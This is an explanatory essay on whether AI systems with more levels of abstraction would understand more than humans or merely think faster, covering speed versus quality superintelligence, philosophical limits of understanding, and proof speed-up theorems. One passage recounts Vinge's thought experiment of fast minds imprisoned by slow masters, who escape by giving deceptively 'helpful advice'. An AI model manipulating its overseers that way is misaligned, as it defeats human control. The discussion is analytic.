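# Whether AI systems with more levels of abstraction would understand more than humans, or only think faster

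## What "more levels of abstraction", "understanding more" and "thinking faster" mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009). He expected it from machines because an artificial neuron can operate about a million times faster than a biological one, and because a machine may also have a better architecture and better ways of learning. He thought the advantages in architecture and learning were harder to predict and possibly more important. If speed is the only advantage, such a machine would think human thoughts in less time. Otherwise, it might think with concepts that people don't have and perhaps couldn't form.

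Mathematics gives a clear example of levels of concepts. A child who knows arithmetic can work out that 3 × 3 is 9. Algebra adds letters that stand for any number, so one equation, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², covers infinitely many calculations. A function is a rule that assigns each input an output, such as x² for each number x, and with practice a student can treat the whole rule as one object with a shape and a slope. At the next level, mathematicians group functions into a space where each point is a function and two functions can be close together or far apart.

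The higher level helps answer questions that arise at a lower level. One such question is whether a population's starting size determines its future when its growth rate depends on its present size. Someone using only arithmetic can fill in a table day by day, but no table settles the question, because it covers one starting size and a finite number of days. In a space of functions, the argument is short. A recipe turns any guess at the population's history into another guess. For well-behaved growth rules, over a short enough stretch of time, the recipe brings any two guesses closer together. There is therefore exactly one history that the recipe leaves unchanged, and that history is the solution.

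A mind with several more levels of abstraction than humans have could treat things as single objects that mathematicians can now describe only in long constructions, if at all. It might need only a few lines to answer some questions that now take a book. People disagree about whether humans could reach the same levels, and how much time and effort that would take.

### Four things called "levels"

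The word "level" is ambiguous here because people use it for at least four things, one of which comes from how AI systems work. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own stored numbers, called parameters, and passes the result to the next layer. Large models have many billions of parameters. Training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes.

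A language model is a neural network that reads the text so far as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the next token. One run of the input through all the network's layers is called a forward pass. Each pass produces one token, which is added to the text before the next pass begins. Many current models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and read it back as input before they answer.

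**Layers.** Network depth is the number of layers a signal crosses in one forward pass. Each layer can build on what earlier layers computed, but a model with twice as many layers does not necessarily have twice as many levels of concepts. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compared a shallower model with a deeper one to test whether deeper models use their extra layers to compose more features into higher-order computations. The results suggested that they instead spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. Deeper models do still generally perform better.

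From here on, "level of abstraction" refers to **concepts defined in terms of other concepts**, as "function" rests on "number". In mathematics, these levels can be roughly counted. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Compression is all you need* (2026) treats the library as a graph in which every theorem and definition points to the items it depends on, down to primitive elements, so each item has a depth above those primitives. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) describes a related quantity, the number of definitions that a checker must unfold to verify a statement. Lean's core program tracks this number, though mathematicians rarely think about it.

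Both counts are rough measures of how many levels of abstraction human concepts have. Lean's rules and its contributors' choices shape the library, and *The Network Structure of Mathlib* reports that 74.2% of the dependencies do not appear in the source code. Some of the levels counted therefore come from the software. Outside mathematics, nobody has a comparable hierarchy whose levels can be counted.

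**Orders of logic.** A first-order statement makes claims about objects, such as that every whole number has a successor. A second-order statement makes claims about properties, such as that any property that 0 has, and that passes from each number to the next, belongs to every whole number. A third-order statement makes claims about properties of properties. A statement's order is separate from how abstract its concepts are. The usual axioms of set theory are first-order, yet mathematicians can express nearly all of modern mathematics in them, including function spaces. The second-order statement above is about whole numbers, which are among the most elementary objects in mathematics.

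A **serial step** is a step of computation that cannot start until the previous one has finished. Suppose someone squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by some huge number N, squares that, and repeats this a million times. Extra helpers would be no use, because each squaring needs the previous result, and nobody knows a general shortcut that doesn't require the factors of N. The number of serial steps is not a measure of abstraction, since this task uses only school arithmetic, while a proof about function spaces can be a dozen steps long. A model can also perform more serial steps than it has layers. If a model with 60 layers writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, it can send intermediate results through up to 60,000 layers in sequence, although its network depth is still 60. There are separate mathematical theorems about what extra layers can compute within one forward pass.

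If a new model is reported to be "deeper" or to "reason for longer", we still need separate evidence to tell whether it has higher concepts.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, distinguished the speed of a mind from its quality. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster. To show that even this would be formidable, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. A prisoner's forty-year career would take about 21 minutes of the masters' time.

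Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like, and relied on a thought experiment about a dog's mind running at very high speed. He also complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, which is only faster. That complaint still has some force, because speed is easier to measure than quality of thought.

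Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who are interested in deliberately limiting AI, point out that a machine with its hardware held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent. Under these definitions, a mind could also be much faster than a human's without being qualitatively smarter.

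The collective form matters less for the present question. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a 2014 online reading group on the book, argues that a comparably fast single mind could do anything a collective could do, at least as well, because a collective has to split its work into parts and spend effort on communication between them. The post answers the objection that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches by saying that one fast system could try different approaches at different times. That seems right, provided the fast system can come up with those approaches.

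Bostrom compared the forms by their "reach". A mind's direct reach is what it can do as it stands, and its indirect reach includes what it could do after building other minds. He held that each form could in time develop the technology to create the others, so their indirect reach is equal. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. The forms differ in direct reach, but he doubted that they could be definitively ranked by it. A speed superintelligence suits tasks with many steps that must happen in sequence, while a collective one suits work that divides into parts. He thought a quality superintelligence might solve problems that the other two could not solve in practice.

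In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) found Bostrom's claim about indirect reach odd. He asked why a vastly faster intelligence would make leaps in quality if speed and quality are independent. Processors have become much faster, he said, but better AI came from better theories and algorithms and from greater capacity. This is a fair description of chips, but Bostrom's claim concerns a fast mind that can do research, which is how better theories and algorithms are found. Wilks also grants that greater capacity let people run computations they had only envisaged before, including deep learning. His doubt applies better to the view that speed would produce quality without any research. Whether or not he is right, a human who builds a machine that understands something does not thereby understand it, so the question about human understanding depends on direct reach.

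A participant in the 2014 reading group proposed a way to tell speed from quality by looking only at performance. If a system's speed improves continuously, the time it needs for each fixed task also shrinks continuously, but if its quality improves continuously, the time for certain tasks may drop suddenly.

Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 shows the difference between thinking faster and understanding more. A mind that is ten times faster does the additions, like everything else, in a tenth of the time. A mind that notices that 1 and 1,000,000 have the same sum as 2 and 999,999, and so on inwards, can treat the list as 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001. It then needs only one multiplication, and a longer list would add hardly any work.

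Another participant replied that thinking faster and understanding more are hard to separate. A better search method appears to be a gain in speed. Its work might grow roughly in proportion to the number of items instead of the square of that number. With a million items, that can cut the work some 50,000-fold, and a designer who can search that many more possibilities will look cleverer. Extra speed can also improve accuracy, since a fast experimenter can repeat a trial until the errors average out. Deadlines make the distinction harder still. If a task takes two years and the test allows one, a system that steadily gets faster will suddenly go from failing to succeeding once its speed has doubled.

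The criterion is still usable if the observer measures how long the system takes on many tasks, instead of whether it passes them. Speed alone shortens every task by about the same factor. If a few tasks become much faster while the rest take as long as before, the system has probably found a better method for those few. This doesn't show that people couldn't learn the method, since a ten-year-old can learn the pairing trick in a minute.

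### What counts as understanding more

Tests of "understanding" need to apply to both people and machines, and not depend on whether a machine has experiences. Four tests are enough, and the pairing trick can illustrate all of them.

- Explaining: the person or machine can say why the answer comes out as it does, here because each step up at one end of the list matches a step down at the other.
- Predicting new cases: it can give the sum for a list it has not met before.
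- Transferring: it can use the idea on a different problem, such as 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, and can tell that pairing from the ends will not work for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8.
- Seeing at once: it grasps directly what others have to derive.

A person can pass some of these tests and fail others. Someone who has memorised the formula n(n + 1)/2 predicts every case correctly but may not know why the doubling list breaks the pattern. A chess master may see a good move immediately but explain it badly. Here, "understanding more" means passing more of the tests, on more subjects.

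Seeing an answer at once is the hardest form of understanding to judge, because it is so similar to thinking fast. A quick answer may come from a higher concept, from a rapid derivation, or from having met the problem before. Slow work is hard to judge for the opposite reason, since a reader can check every line of a long proof, agree that each follows from the last, and still be unable to explain the result or predict the next case. If that reader counts as understanding the proof, speed could account for nearly all of an AI system's advantage over humans. If not, more time may lead to the right answer without leading to understanding.

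### Three views of the gap

The speed-only view holds that a human could understand anything a machine could, given enough time and external memory (paper, files or anything else that stores intermediate results). Members of the reading group raised the best-known argument for this view, which is that a person with a pencil can carry out the steps of any computation, very slowly, so a better mind might only be a radically faster one. Others answered that following a procedure differs from working out which procedure to follow.

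On the practical-gap view, humans could in principle reach the machine's understanding, but doing so would take more time or memory than any human has. This is consistent with the speed-only view about what is possible in principle, and a difference in speed alone could create such a gap. If a machine thinks a million times faster than a person, a year of its work corresponds to a million years of human work. Higher concepts could also create a practical gap if learning them took longer than a human life.

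The in-principle-gap view is the stronger claim that a machine could understand some things that humans could not, whatever time and aids they had. An early *FAQ* on superintelligence reports a similar belief, that there could be an intellect no human brain could match, however fast the brain ran. Anyone who holds the full view also has to explain why unlimited notes would not help.

Evidence does not bear on the three views equally. If people learn something that a machine discovered, they were capable of understanding that particular thing. If they try for ten years and fail, the failure is consistent with both a practical gap and an in-principle gap, but the machine may also have explained its discovery badly.

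## Philosophical arguments about whether anything is beyond human understanding

Because a failure to learn something fits both a practical gap and an in-principle gap, philosophers have looked for general arguments. The best known is the one about a person with a pencil, which starts from a fact about computers. However advanced a computer is, it works by simple steps, such as reading a symbol, writing a symbol and looking up what to do next. Alan Turing, who described an all-purpose computing machine in 1936, modelled it on a clerk with pencil and paper. Set out in full, the argument runs:

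1. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation.
2. Whatever a machine does when it understands an explanation is a computation.
3. So a person can carry out that computation.
4. Anyone who carries out the computation understands the explanation.
5. So no explanation that a machine could understand is closed to people.

Short versions of the argument tend to leave out line 4, the one most open to doubt. Suppose a clerk runs a language model with 100 billion parameters by hand. Each token takes roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications, so at one operation a second, without sleep, the clerk needs more than 6,000 years per token. The output might be an explanation of a new theorem, but the clerk would see only decimals and could get every one right without learning what the theorem was about.

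The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols. Some critics reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man alone does not. Without the rulebook, he can't explain his answers, deal with a new question or use what he wrote for anything else. Understanding can also come without computing, as when a person sees that 2 to the power of 1,000,000 is even without working out any of its 300,000 or so digits.

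A defender could make the weaker claim that the clerk could stop calculating and study the program until its results made sense. People do come to understand unfamiliar procedures this way. But doing so takes insight, and the theory of computation guarantees only that the clerk can follow the steps.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, gives a more developed version in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand any explanation that any other being could. In the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch split his answer into hardware and software.

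On hardware, he said that a brain can run any program, limited only by speed and memory. He didn't think those limits could permanently separate people from machines, because if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

A software limit would put some concepts out of our reach whatever speed and memory we had. Deutsch mentioned that the astronomer Martin Rees believes there is such a limit. Just as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics, extraterrestrials might comprehend something that we can't because their brains suit it. Deutsch replied that any such special equipment in a brain could only be another computer. If one part of the brain supplies mathematical insight, it affects other parts through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same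 job, so a person born without that part could gain the insight by adding the device.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks insight requires something beyond computation, but Rees's argument doesn't depend on that view. It requires only that our present brains lack the necessary equipment, which Deutsch proposes to add.

Deutsch also asks anyone who declares a problem insoluble to explain why it is. Mathematics has real examples, such as functions whose values no procedure can work out in every case. Even if the laws of physics contained such a function, he said, physicists could write it as f(x) and study its properties. They would lose some predictions but could still understand the laws. That seems right, but it means that people can understand something without being able to compute it, which weakens any argument that infers universal understanding from universal computation. Deutsch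 therefore needs another reason to think people can reach every explanation, and he argues that each proposed limit is a bad explanation because people could make the same sort of claim about anything. He accepts that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong.

Patel asked whether all humans can explain what the smartest humans can. He cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people can't add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, such differences come from software, meaning what people have learned and what they want to learn. For example, an acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that an unmeasured factor could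 produce the correlation, such as how parents respond to a trait that both twins have.

The twin studies don't settle the question, because people who learn at different speeds could still all reach the same ideas. But Deutsch's view is very hard to test, because whenever someone fails to learn something, he can reply that they didn't want to learn it enough or came from the wrong culture. His case would be stronger if he said what kind of failure would count against it.

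### One threshold and none above it

A simpler version of universality is popular in online debates about superintelligence. Its defenders point out that human civilisation builds aircraft and rockets, which chimpanzees would never build however long they tried, and that nobody has named a comparable feat that a superintelligence could manage and humanity never could. They conclude that the only threshold lies between animals and humans. They accept that a superintelligence could have a much larger working memory and follow many lines of thought at once, so it might solve in weeks problems that would take people centuries, but they think people would eventually solve them too.

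Deutsch uses number systems as a model for this kind of threshold. Some ways of writing numbers run out of symbols, but with ten digits and a rule about position we can write any whole number, and no other system could write more of them. The ten digits are universal only for whole numbers, though. Fractions and the square root of minus one each needed another invention, so a system can cover everything its users have thought of and still leave things out.

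A chimpanzee that could reason about ants might use the same argument. It could list what chimpanzees can do that ants can't, fail to think of anything beyond chimpanzees, and conclude that no such thing exists. We should therefore expect to be unable to name a feat beyond humanity, whether or not such feats exist.

The threshold view also needs creativity to be all or nothing. Patel gave the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door. The cat seems to have formed a theory and tested it, and if cats have a limited kind of creativity, humans might have a limited kind too. Deutsch thought that an inherited program for jumping onto branches could explain the cat's behaviour, and that real creativity looks more like telling a story. He may be right about the cat, but minds that can tell stories could still differ in how creative they are, and humans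 seem to differ a great deal in how good they are at finding explanations. Defenders of the threshold say that all healthy adults are above it and differ only in how long they take. On this view, someone with good teachers and a lifetime to spend could learn almost any one theorem, but it's harder to believe that everyone could have discovered quantum mechanics.

Some critics argue from evolution that we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have built civilisations, because people built them very soon, on an evolutionary timescale, after becoming clever enough. But this timing favours neither side, since anyone who believes in the threshold would also expect the first species to cross it to start accumulating knowledge at once.

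### Limited memory and extended humans

A Turing machine has unlimited tape to write on, but people and real computers have limited storage, so for every real computer some programs are too large to fit. Even with more paper for notes, a person can think about only a few items at a time, as measurements of working memory confirm. If a theory made sense only to someone who could consider a hundred interacting parts at once, a person might check every line of it and never see how it worked. The limit on how much we can hold in mind would then also limit which theories we can understand.

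The best reply is that people use chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern that the mind handles as one unit, as a fluent reader takes in a word without spelling it out. Levels of abstraction help in the same way, because a student who treats a function as one object doesn't have to remember its values. People can understand a theory with a hundred parts if the parts fall into ten groups and each group can be treated as one unit. They may not be able to understand a disease caused jointly by a hundred genes if the effect of each gene depends on all the others. Nobody knows whether every theory worth having can be broken into chunks, and much of the disagreement between the practical-gap and in-principle-gap views is about this question.

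Deutsch could answer that technology can extend working memory too. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of his position, objects that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, so augmentation can't show that human intelligence is universal. Vinge raised a similar problem about living forever. A mind that kept growing would eventually be everything the original was and vastly more, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with its earlier self.

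In Deutsch's defence, writing and schooling have already changed what people can think, and they are still people. Someone whose brain grew slowly over a thousand years might remain the same person and come to understand everything a machine understands. But they couldn't explain it all to their younger self, any more than a physicist could explain semiconductors to herself at five. The speed-only view allows extra time and external memory but not new brain tissue, so if Deutsch has to rely on new tissue, he is defending a claim about what people could become.

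### Dogs, rats and closed minds

The opposite argument starts with animals. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take about nine hours, and the dog would presumably still know no algebra. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Deutsch similarly guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone changed its neurons in enough detail. In both examples, the wiring matters for animals, but neither example settles whether humans would also need rewiring to understand what some machines could understand.

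In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued from biology that human minds must have limits. The genes that make us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects that whatever lets people form some theories likewise keeps them from forming others. Rats never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they have no concept of a prime. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could solve in principle, from mysteries, which they could not, and he notes that a mystery for one species may be easy for another. On chomsky.info (2020), he said there should be limits on the questions we can formulate as well as on those we can answer.

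Chomsky considers it a truism that human understanding has limits, and he names Deutsch's book as a recent example of the opposing view. It is hard to deny that human minds have some limits, but his argument doesn't show where they are. Chomsky also points out that people can't navigate as ants and bees do, though instruments sometimes let us match them. But scientists have worked out a good deal about how these insects find their way, so lacking the ability did not stop people from understanding it.

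The Conversation's *Human intelligence* describes a related argument that there are bound to be things we will never understand, because evolution shaped our brains for survival and reproduction. It calls this a curious form of pessimism. The argument can't show this by itself, since evolution didn't shape our brains for number theory either, yet we can do it.

The philosopher Colin McGinn defined such a limit more exactly in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property or theory. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never think of atoms, so much of the physical world would baffle it, though it might still notice there was something to explain.

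McGinn thinks that people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he sees no way for us to form a concept of that property:

- Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
- Looking at the brain shows us things in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems to explain an experience.
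- Theorising from what we observe in the brain gives us only the concepts needed to explain those observations, which are all physical.

On this account, greater general intelligence would not help. McGinn says that our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail if they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. By the same reasoning, a machine that added fifty levels of abstraction to concepts formed this way would also fail, but one that formed its basic concepts differently might find the problem easy. McGinn points to mathematics, which seems to depend on neither perception nor introspection, as a hint of what such a mind might be like.

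McGinn's evidence is open to question, because people can be deeply baffled by something that their successors explain. McGinn mentions that John Locke thought the true science of matter was forever beyond us, and that Locke now looks wrong. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, add that being unable to produce the true theory of something is different from having the theory but being unable to make intuitive sense of it. They argue that McGinn's evidence consists of our bewilderment, so at most it shows that we couldn't make intuitive sense of the true theory, though we might still find it.

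Chomsky describes a similar case in the history of physics. Newton's theory of gravity worked, but Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another without contact. Later physicists got used to the idea. Chomsky thinks they lowered their aim from understanding the world to finding theories they could understand.

Vlerick and Boudry's objection is a better defense of human science than of human understanding. People could use a true theory that made no sense to them to predict new cases, but they might not be able to explain the results. A machine that could explain the results and use the same ideas elsewhere would understand more than people did, even though both had the same equations.

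### Whether language makes a difference

Nobody can tell a dog what a prime number is, and a dog can't ask questions, take notes or leave a half-finished idea for the next generation. People could do all of this with a superior mind that was willing to teach them. Language therefore removes some of the most obvious reasons why Vinge's dog learns nothing, and makes it less likely that people would fail as completely as the dog does.

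A finite vocabulary and a grammar yield endlessly many sentences, but all of them could be about the same range of things, so this may not remove every limit on what people can understand. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) stresses how limited human language is, and asks whether mathematics, which people ultimately formulate in language, is deeply limited too. The usual reply is that people extend their languages when they need to, as mathematicians have done many times. However, somebody has to have an idea before naming it, and people who couldn't form a concept wouldn't notice that a word for it was missing.

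A machine could give us the word, but we might not understand it. Fermat's last theorem, for example, takes one sentence to state, but very few people can follow its proof. We are probably more like a newcomer at a specialists' seminar than like a dog. The newcomer understands some of the sentences, can ask about the rest, and may or may not catch up.

### Wolfram on bigger brains

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram asks what minds with many more neurons than ours could do. His answer depends on his account of abstraction. He begins with computational irreducibility, the idea that for many systems the only general way to find out what will happen is to run their rules step by step. The repeated squaring described earlier seems to be an example. No brain, however large, can get around irreducibility, so a better machine can only run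 the steps faster.

Any irreducible system also has some features that a mind can work out without following every step. Wolfram calls these "pockets of computational reducibility". For example, a gas has too many molecules to track, but a simple law relates its pressure, volume and temperature. In his account, concepts capture such pockets, and because the pockets form networks, people can build concepts on other concepts. A tower of abstraction, such as the one from numbers to functions to spaces of functions, is one path through such a network. There are infinitely many other paths, and people have followed only a few.

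If Wolfram is right, whether an AI system could understand more than humans or only think faster depends partly on the problem. Speed is the only possible advantage on problems that have no shortcut, but on others the right concept can replace the calculation, as the pairing trick does.

Wolfram expects a bigger brain to hold more pockets in mind and to reach further into the network, though no finite brain could reach all of it. A human language has perhaps 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can contain millions of clusters of activity that look like concepts, most of which have no name in any human language. Wolfram leaves open whether these are useful ideas or by-products of compressing data. He is more confident about analogies between distant fields, such as applying an idea from relativity theory to evolution. Finding one requires knowing a lot about both fields, and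 there has long been too much knowledge for one person to learn. He thinks bigger brains or AI systems could do something here that is fundamentally "beyond us".

Another of his remarks suggests a smaller gap. In his experience, most higher abstractions do not feel "structurally different" once he understands them. The same patterns of reasoning apply to different things. He allows some exceptions, such as his discovery that very simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour, which led him to a new way of thinking.

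This evidence is biased, because Wolfram can report only on abstractions he managed to understand. If others were structurally different and closed to human minds, he would never have encountered them. He does mention that combinators, which are more than a century old, may be too abstract for us. They express computations such as addition as pure rearrangements of symbols, and most people find them almost impenetrable. But he suspects that they are beyond all brain-like systems, so bigger brains might do no better.

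Stephen Wolfram's observations about learning are more useful. He designed the Wolfram Language, a programming language, and has watched people, including himself, get used to functions that operate on other functions. They spend months or years on particular cases and then grasp the general idea, often rather quickly. They can normally go up only one level of abstraction at a time. Over four decades, some ideas that once seemed abstruse have become familiar, and understanding them now takes education rather than a bigger brain.

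If each level takes two years to learn, a forty-year career covers twenty levels, and no one person could learn a machine's concept thirty levels up, even if every step is learnable. Shortcuts could change this. Universal computation was discovered late in history, but Wolfram notes that it's now quite easy to explain without all the ideas that led to it. He suspects that reaching higher levels depends partly on education and partly on the brain's capacity, but he doesn't say how much on each.

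Wolfram also expects that a bigger brain could give us a rough, simplified account of its thinking. We might still miss many of its abstractions, like a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes only "sit" or "fetch". A simplified account may be enough to predict a few cases, but people who had only that would probably fail the tests of explaining and transferring.

### Which view each argument supports

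The pencil-and-paper argument would establish the speed-only view if carrying out a computation were enough for understanding. Deutsch's argument supports the same view if people can already reach every explanation with the brains they have. If they need new hardware in their brains, his argument is compatible with AI systems understanding things that people without that hardware could not, even in principle. The single-threshold argument supports the speed-only view about what is possible in principle, but its defenders can still accept a practical gap, since no one lives long enough to do centuries of work.

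Chomsky's and McGinn's arguments support the view that some possible minds could understand things humans cannot, even in principle. Neither shows that a machine with more levels of abstraction would be one of those minds, and McGinn gives a reason to doubt it. If Vlerick and Boudry are right, humans might find every true theory and still be unable, even in principle, to understand some of them. Vinge's example of a sped-up dog shows that some minds could not reach human understanding just by thinking faster. It supports a similar limit for humans only if some machines are as far above humans as humans are above dogs.

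Wolfram's essay best fits a practical gap, because he thinks that bigger brains would reach further and that the higher levels people have reached are mostly familiar in kind. The objection from limited working memory supports a practical gap if people could break every theory into chunks given enough time, and an in-principle gap if some theories can't be broken up that way.

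## Proofs that abstraction shortens reasoning

Planning a journey shows how one extra level of abstraction can save more work than a large gain in speed. Suppose a trip from Leeds to a hotel in Lisbon takes 12 small steps, with 10 choices at each. A planner who can't tell which sequences are promising has to search blindly through 10^12 (a trillion) of them. Now suppose the steps fall into four groups of three, such as getting to the airport, and the planner knows 10 useful groups to choose from at each stage. The planner searches the 10^4 sequences of groups, chooses one, and then searches 10^3 sequences of steps within each of its four groups, for a total of 14,000 sequences.

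At a million sequences a second, the blind search takes eleven and a half days and the search with groups takes about a seventieth of a second. Even if the blind search ran 1,000 times faster, it would still take about 17 minutes, some 70,000 times as long as the search with groups at the original speed. Longer plans make this worse because each extra step multiplies the blind search's work by 10, so a thousandfold gain in speed allows only three more steps in the same time.

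### Planning with several levels

A planner can also put groups into larger groups. The computer scientist Richard Korf concluded in 1987 that with a hierarchy of abstractions, planning time can grow in proportion to the length of the plan instead of exponentially. The table below extends the journey example to show how. At every level, three items make up one item of the level above, and there are 10 choices for each item.

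| Steps in the plan | Blind search | One upper level | As many levels as fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10^9 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 27 | 10^27 | about 10^9 | 13,000 |
| 81 | 10^81 | about 10^27 | 40,000 |

With one upper level, finding the 81-step plan would take about 30 years on a computer that checked a billion billion sequences a second. With three upper levels, finding it requires checking 40,000 sequences, and tripling the length of the plan about triples the work.

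Korf's result requires a hierarchy in which each level is smaller than the one below by about the same factor, and a planner that can fill in the details of each upper-level plan. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* also proves that planning in levels can reduce an exponential search to a linear one. It states the assumptions behind the proof and notes that they would be hard to guarantee in general.

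The proofs assume that useful groups exist. A combination lock with 12 dials and 10 digits on each has 10^12 settings and no useful groups, because getting three dials right makes no difference until the other nine are right too. Computationally irreducible problems don't allow this kind of shortcut either.

The groups also have to be independent. If an expensive train to the airport leaves too little money for the hotel, the planner has to reconsider steps that seemed settled. In the worst case, every choice affects every other, and the planner has to search all 12 steps together, which brings back the trillion sequences. A milder problem is an upper-level plan that can't work, perhaps because the flight leaves before the first train arrives. If the planner had to fill in all 10,000 upper-level plans before finding one that worked, it would search about 40 million sequences, far more than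 14,000 but still 25,000 times fewer than blind search.

Finally, the planner needs the groups in advance, and the figure of 14,000 doesn't include the work of discovering them. Programs can sometimes do that work too. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* describes an algorithm that found its own levels for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. However, the puzzle is much more regular than most practical problems.

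### Gödel's speed-up theorem

The journey example uses numbers chosen to make the point, but logicians have proved that some gains from abstraction exceed any fixed gain in speed. The logician Kurt Gödel announced the first such result in 1936. It compares versions of arithmetic of different orders. First-order arithmetic covers only whole numbers, while second-order arithmetic also covers sets of them.

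Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, gives a modern statement of the theorem. Let g be any function that a computer could calculate, however fast it grows, and let l be the number of steps a statement needs in the next order up. Then infinitely many statements provable in the lower order need more than g(l) steps there. For example, g(l) could be a million times l, or a 1 followed by l zeros. So a reasoner who stays in the lower order can't make up for the missing order by speeding up by any fixed factor, even a million.

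Gödel measured the length of proofs in steps, but he never published a proof of his theorem. Other logicians later proved it for length measured in symbols, and Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for steps in ordinary arithmetic. Some families of statements all have higher-order proofs within the same fixed number of steps, while their shortest lower-order proofs grow without limit.

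The following sentence shows how abstraction can shorten a proof: "This sentence cannot be proved in first-order arithmetic in fewer than a googolplex symbols." A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

1. If the sentence were false, it would have a proof in first-order arithmetic, and first-order arithmetic would prove something false.
2. First-order arithmetic proves only truths, so the sentence is true and has no proof shorter than a googolplex of symbols.
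3. It does have a longer proof, which lists every shorter string of symbols and checks that none of them proves the sentence.
4. In second-order arithmetic, one can prove that first-order arithmetic proves only truths. The first two steps then become a short proof.

The higher order helps here because it lets us reason about the lower system as a whole rather than check its proofs one by one. This sentence is not interesting in itself, and a sceptic might suspect that large speed-ups occur only for sentences about their own proofs. Buss's 1994 paper gives a second proof of the theorem that avoids self-reference, which partly answers this worry.

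Moving up an order also makes new statements provable. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, quotes Gödel's remark that the higher order, besides proving new things, makes it possible "to shorten, by an extraordinary amount, infinitely many of the proofs already available". One of the new theorems is that first-order arithmetic contains no contradiction, which first-order arithmetic itself cannot prove, however long anyone tries. A reasoner confined to the lower order would therefore find some statements impractical to prove and others impossible. People are not confined in this way, since a mathematician can adopt the axioms of the next order.

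### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos published a more natural example in *A Curious Inference* (1987), which Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out in full. It concerns a function f that takes two whole numbers. Suppose also that some numbers are red. Boolos's five premises are then:

1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
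3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 is red.
5. If a number is red, the next number is red.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) is red. Most people see at once that this follows, because the last two premises make every whole number red.

The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5). The first row, f(1, x), is 2x. The second row is 2 to the power of x. The third is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and a stack of only five is a number with almost 20,000 digits. f(5, 5) is vastly larger than f(4, 4).

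Someone limited to first-order reasoning from the premises has to argue, more or less, that 1 is red, so 2 is red, so 3 is red, and so on up to f(5, 5). Boolos proved that in a standard textbook system of first-order logic, every derivation of the conclusion has at least f(4, 4) symbols, which he pointed out is more than any creature or device that could physically exist would ever write down.

His second-order proof avoids the counting by introducing a new concept. Call a set of numbers inductive if it contains 1 and, along with any number in it, the next number as well. Let N be the set of numbers that belong to every inductive set. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

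- N is itself inductive, so it contains 5. The red numbers also form an inductive set, so everything in N is red.
- The first row of f never leaves N, because it starts at 2 and goes up by 2 each time.
- If one row never leaves N, neither does the next. The next row also starts at 2, and by the third premise each later entry comes from applying the row above to the entry before it.
- So f(5, 5) is in N, and is therefore red.

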